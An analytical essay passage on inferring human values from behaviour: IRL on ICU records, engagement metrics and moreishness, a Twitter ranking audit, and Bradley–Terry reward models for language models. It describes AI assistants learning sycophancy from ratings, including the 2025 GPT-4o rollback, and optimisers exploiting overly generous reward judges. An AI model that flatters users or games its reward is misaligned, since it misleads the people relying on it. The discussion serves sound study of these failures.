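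The same records could come from skilled doctors who used information missing from the data, or from careless doctors whose data is complete. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are skilled and ask how much information would have to be missing. Their method first finds the single reward function that best explains the records. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the rewards separately for each patient's stay, making the smallest adjustments it can that leave the doctors' actions looking nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that a lot of information is missing.

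In simulated navigation tasks, the average size of the adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined the route and 2.7 when two independent facts did. The researchers then used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave these patients fluids, a drug to raise the pressure, both, or neither. With all 14 recorded clinical variables and the time, ordinary IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89 per cent.

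The rise to 89 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adjustments raised the match from 55 to 90 per cent even when the method used only the time and none of the patient's measurements. The high figure therefore mainly reflects the freedom to fit each stay separately. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It fell from 13.7 to 5.6 when the clinical variables were available, and hardly changed when the researchers added only variables that predict little.

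This supports the claim that the records may leave out much of what guided the clinicians, but it doesn't show what is missing or what the clinicians valued. The assumption that clinicians act nearly optimally is itself a model of their mistakes, and it would make a bad habit that affects only some patients look like missing information.

### Routes, stories and feeds

Some products already act on inferred preferences. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published real-world application of IRL is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano gave driving from one place to another as an example of a task simple enough for a crude model of mistakes,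 and this result supports his view. Most travellers have a clear aim and find out within the hour if a route is bad.

Inferring what people value is harder with entertainment. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study of fiction that readers buy chapter by chapter. The researchers assumed that leaving the story is worth exactly zero, so that they could separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from their hopes for the next. They used the inferred preferences to decide where a publisher should charge. Making weaker chapters free and charging for the most gripping ones kept people reading and raised revenue. In a model of this kind, anyone who reads on expects to gain from it, but many people who stay up late with a story or a feed wish they had stopped earlier.

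#### The impulsive and reflective selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such people to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. With a bowl of salad, refilling would probably be right. The host means well in both cases but can't tell from the eating alone whether the guest wants more.

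Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit a platform, and gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The time spent on each item would be worth W if used elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self so strongly that the user moves straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

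A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, the user gains nothing and loses W each time. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if the second figure would be negative, the user stays away.

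Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Reflective self's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform measures only session length, the metric rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing that changes. The level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero utility.

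The platform could also have reached an average session of 15 items by making its content better. With p at 0 and q at about 0.933, the user's utility would be 7.5. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether its users are delighted or about to leave.

The two changes often come together, because gripping content can also be good. Suppose v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off with p at about 0.68, which gives sessions of about 12 items and a utility of 9.7. Engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.93 and sessions average 24 items, by which point utility has fallen to zero. Some impulsive appeal therefore helps the user, and a platform that removed all of it would remove too much.

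In this model the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, and the harm comes entirely from treating what people do as what they want. Real platforms also pursue advertising revenue, which could make matters worse. But the argument is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption themselves, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would agree about the crisps, but the assumption is less obviously right for someone whose reflective self never lets them enjoy themselves.

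#### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with those they would have seen in a newest-first list. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

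The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, we would expect this kind of gap between engagement and what people say they want, but the audit doesn't show that impulse caused it.

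Unlike the studies of road-crossing and cooking, this audit is evidence about what people want, if their answers are more reliable than their clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that give this assumption some support, in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. But a person who reads angry tweets every day and tells a researcher that they would rather not may be giving the answer that sounds respectable.

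Milli and colleagues also explored a feed ranked by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have given people more of what they already agreed with. Someone who thinks people ought to hear opposing views will see this as a fault, while someone who takes the users at their word will see it as what they asked for. The designers of a feed have to choose between these views, and they can't do that by measuring engagement better.

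### Language models trained on human ratings

When developers of AI assistants fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of replies, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula from the dessert example with b set to 1. The model assumes that a rater sometimes picks the worse reply, but less than half the time. Collecting more ratings can't change this assumption, so the formula is a hardcoded mistake model.

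The formula doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. Some early IRL work used it for people who try to choose the best option but sometimes fail. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same equation by assuming that people choose perfectly. In the economists' version, each option's reward includes a part the person knows about and the observer doesn't, such as a craving for fruit on a particular evening.

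The two readings have different implications for whether an AI should always serve cake. For the person who picks cake on 70 per cent of evenings, the average utility of cake is 0.85 if that of fruit is set at 0. If the fruit evenings are slips, the person's own choices give them 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.59 per evening, and an AI that always serves cake raises this to 0.85. If they really wanted fruit on those evenings, their own choices give them ln(1 + exp(0.85)), or about 1.20, and the same AI makes them worse off. Similarly, when 30 of 100 raters prefer the shorter of two replies, they may have been careless or may have needed a short answer. Training an assistant to produce whichever reply has the higher average reward treats them as careless.

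#### When raters like the wrong answer

The formula fails more seriously when people all make the same mistake. Suppose someone asks an assistant to assess their business plan. A candid reply would be worth 1 more to them than a flattering one, but when they rate the replies, the pleasure of being praised adds 1.4 to the flattering reply's appeal. People would then prefer the flattering reply in about 60 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward function would score it 0.4 higher. More ratings would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Letting b differ between careful and careless raters would change the size of the gap, but the flattering reply would still score higher. An assistant trained to maximise this reward would learn to flatter in every such conversation, not just 60 per cent of them.

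In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off.

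The episode is a clear case of the assumption behind the Bradley–Terry formula failing, because the ratings favoured replies that people didn't want on reflection. It doesn't test the formula itself, since a thumbs-up rates one reply and doesn't compare two. Like session length on a platform, the ratings recorded a reaction in the moment, so collecting more of them could not have revealed the error. OpenAI found it because people outside the rating process complained, and its staff judged that the complaints should count for more than the ratings. That judgement used a mistake model that the training method did not contain.

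Public complaints worked here because crude flattery is easy to recognise. A user who follows subtly flattering career advice may never learn what a candid adviser would have said, and would keep rating the flattering advice highly.

### Does a language model's grasp of values solve the problem?

Language models can discuss human values well. Asked about the student who keeps missing deadlines, a current model will talk about procrastination rather than suggest that the student enjoys missing them. It may add that the student would probably be grateful for an earlier reminder. This looks very much like the separation of values from mistakes that Christiano thought nobody could write down, and a developer could get it from the model without having to write it down.

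It also resembles Armstrong's optimistic case, in which an AI learns about human biases mostly from what people have written. In one recent example, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' clarification program did well in simulated household tasks by drawing on a language model's general knowledge of what users might want. Inferring as much from choices alone would have taken far more data. Language models therefore seem to make the inference much easier for narrow tasks.

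The main objection is that a model can understand values without pursuing them. GPT-4o could have explained why flattery makes for bad advice, but this ability had no influence on the ratings that shaped its behaviour. Abels and colleagues also found that questionnaires were a poor guide to how language models played games, which is another reason to be wary of relying on what models say.

A developer could respond by using the model's judgement as the reward instead of human ratings, which would probably have caught the flattery. But a judgement that works in conversation may not be accurate enough to maximise. A person who talks to a model sees its answers to ordinary questions, whereas an AI that maximises the model's judgement searches for cases where that judgement is too generous. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a single wrong reward was enough to produce the worst possible outcome.

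The model's answers also depend on whose assumptions it has learned. Given a description of someone who asks for fruit every morning and eats cake every night, it will probably answer that they want fruit and give in to temptation, since people usually write about cake that way. But people were almost evenly divided when they judged a similar case, Evans and colleagues' walker. The model's answer can include the common view and describe the disagreement, but that doesn't establish which view is right about this person.

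For a missed deadline or a badly chosen meeting time, the common view is usually good enough, and the person can correct the AI when it isn't. Ambitious value learning also needs answers about lives and societies unlike any that people have written about. A language model will answer those questions just as fluently, but people will find it much harder to tell whether the answers are good.
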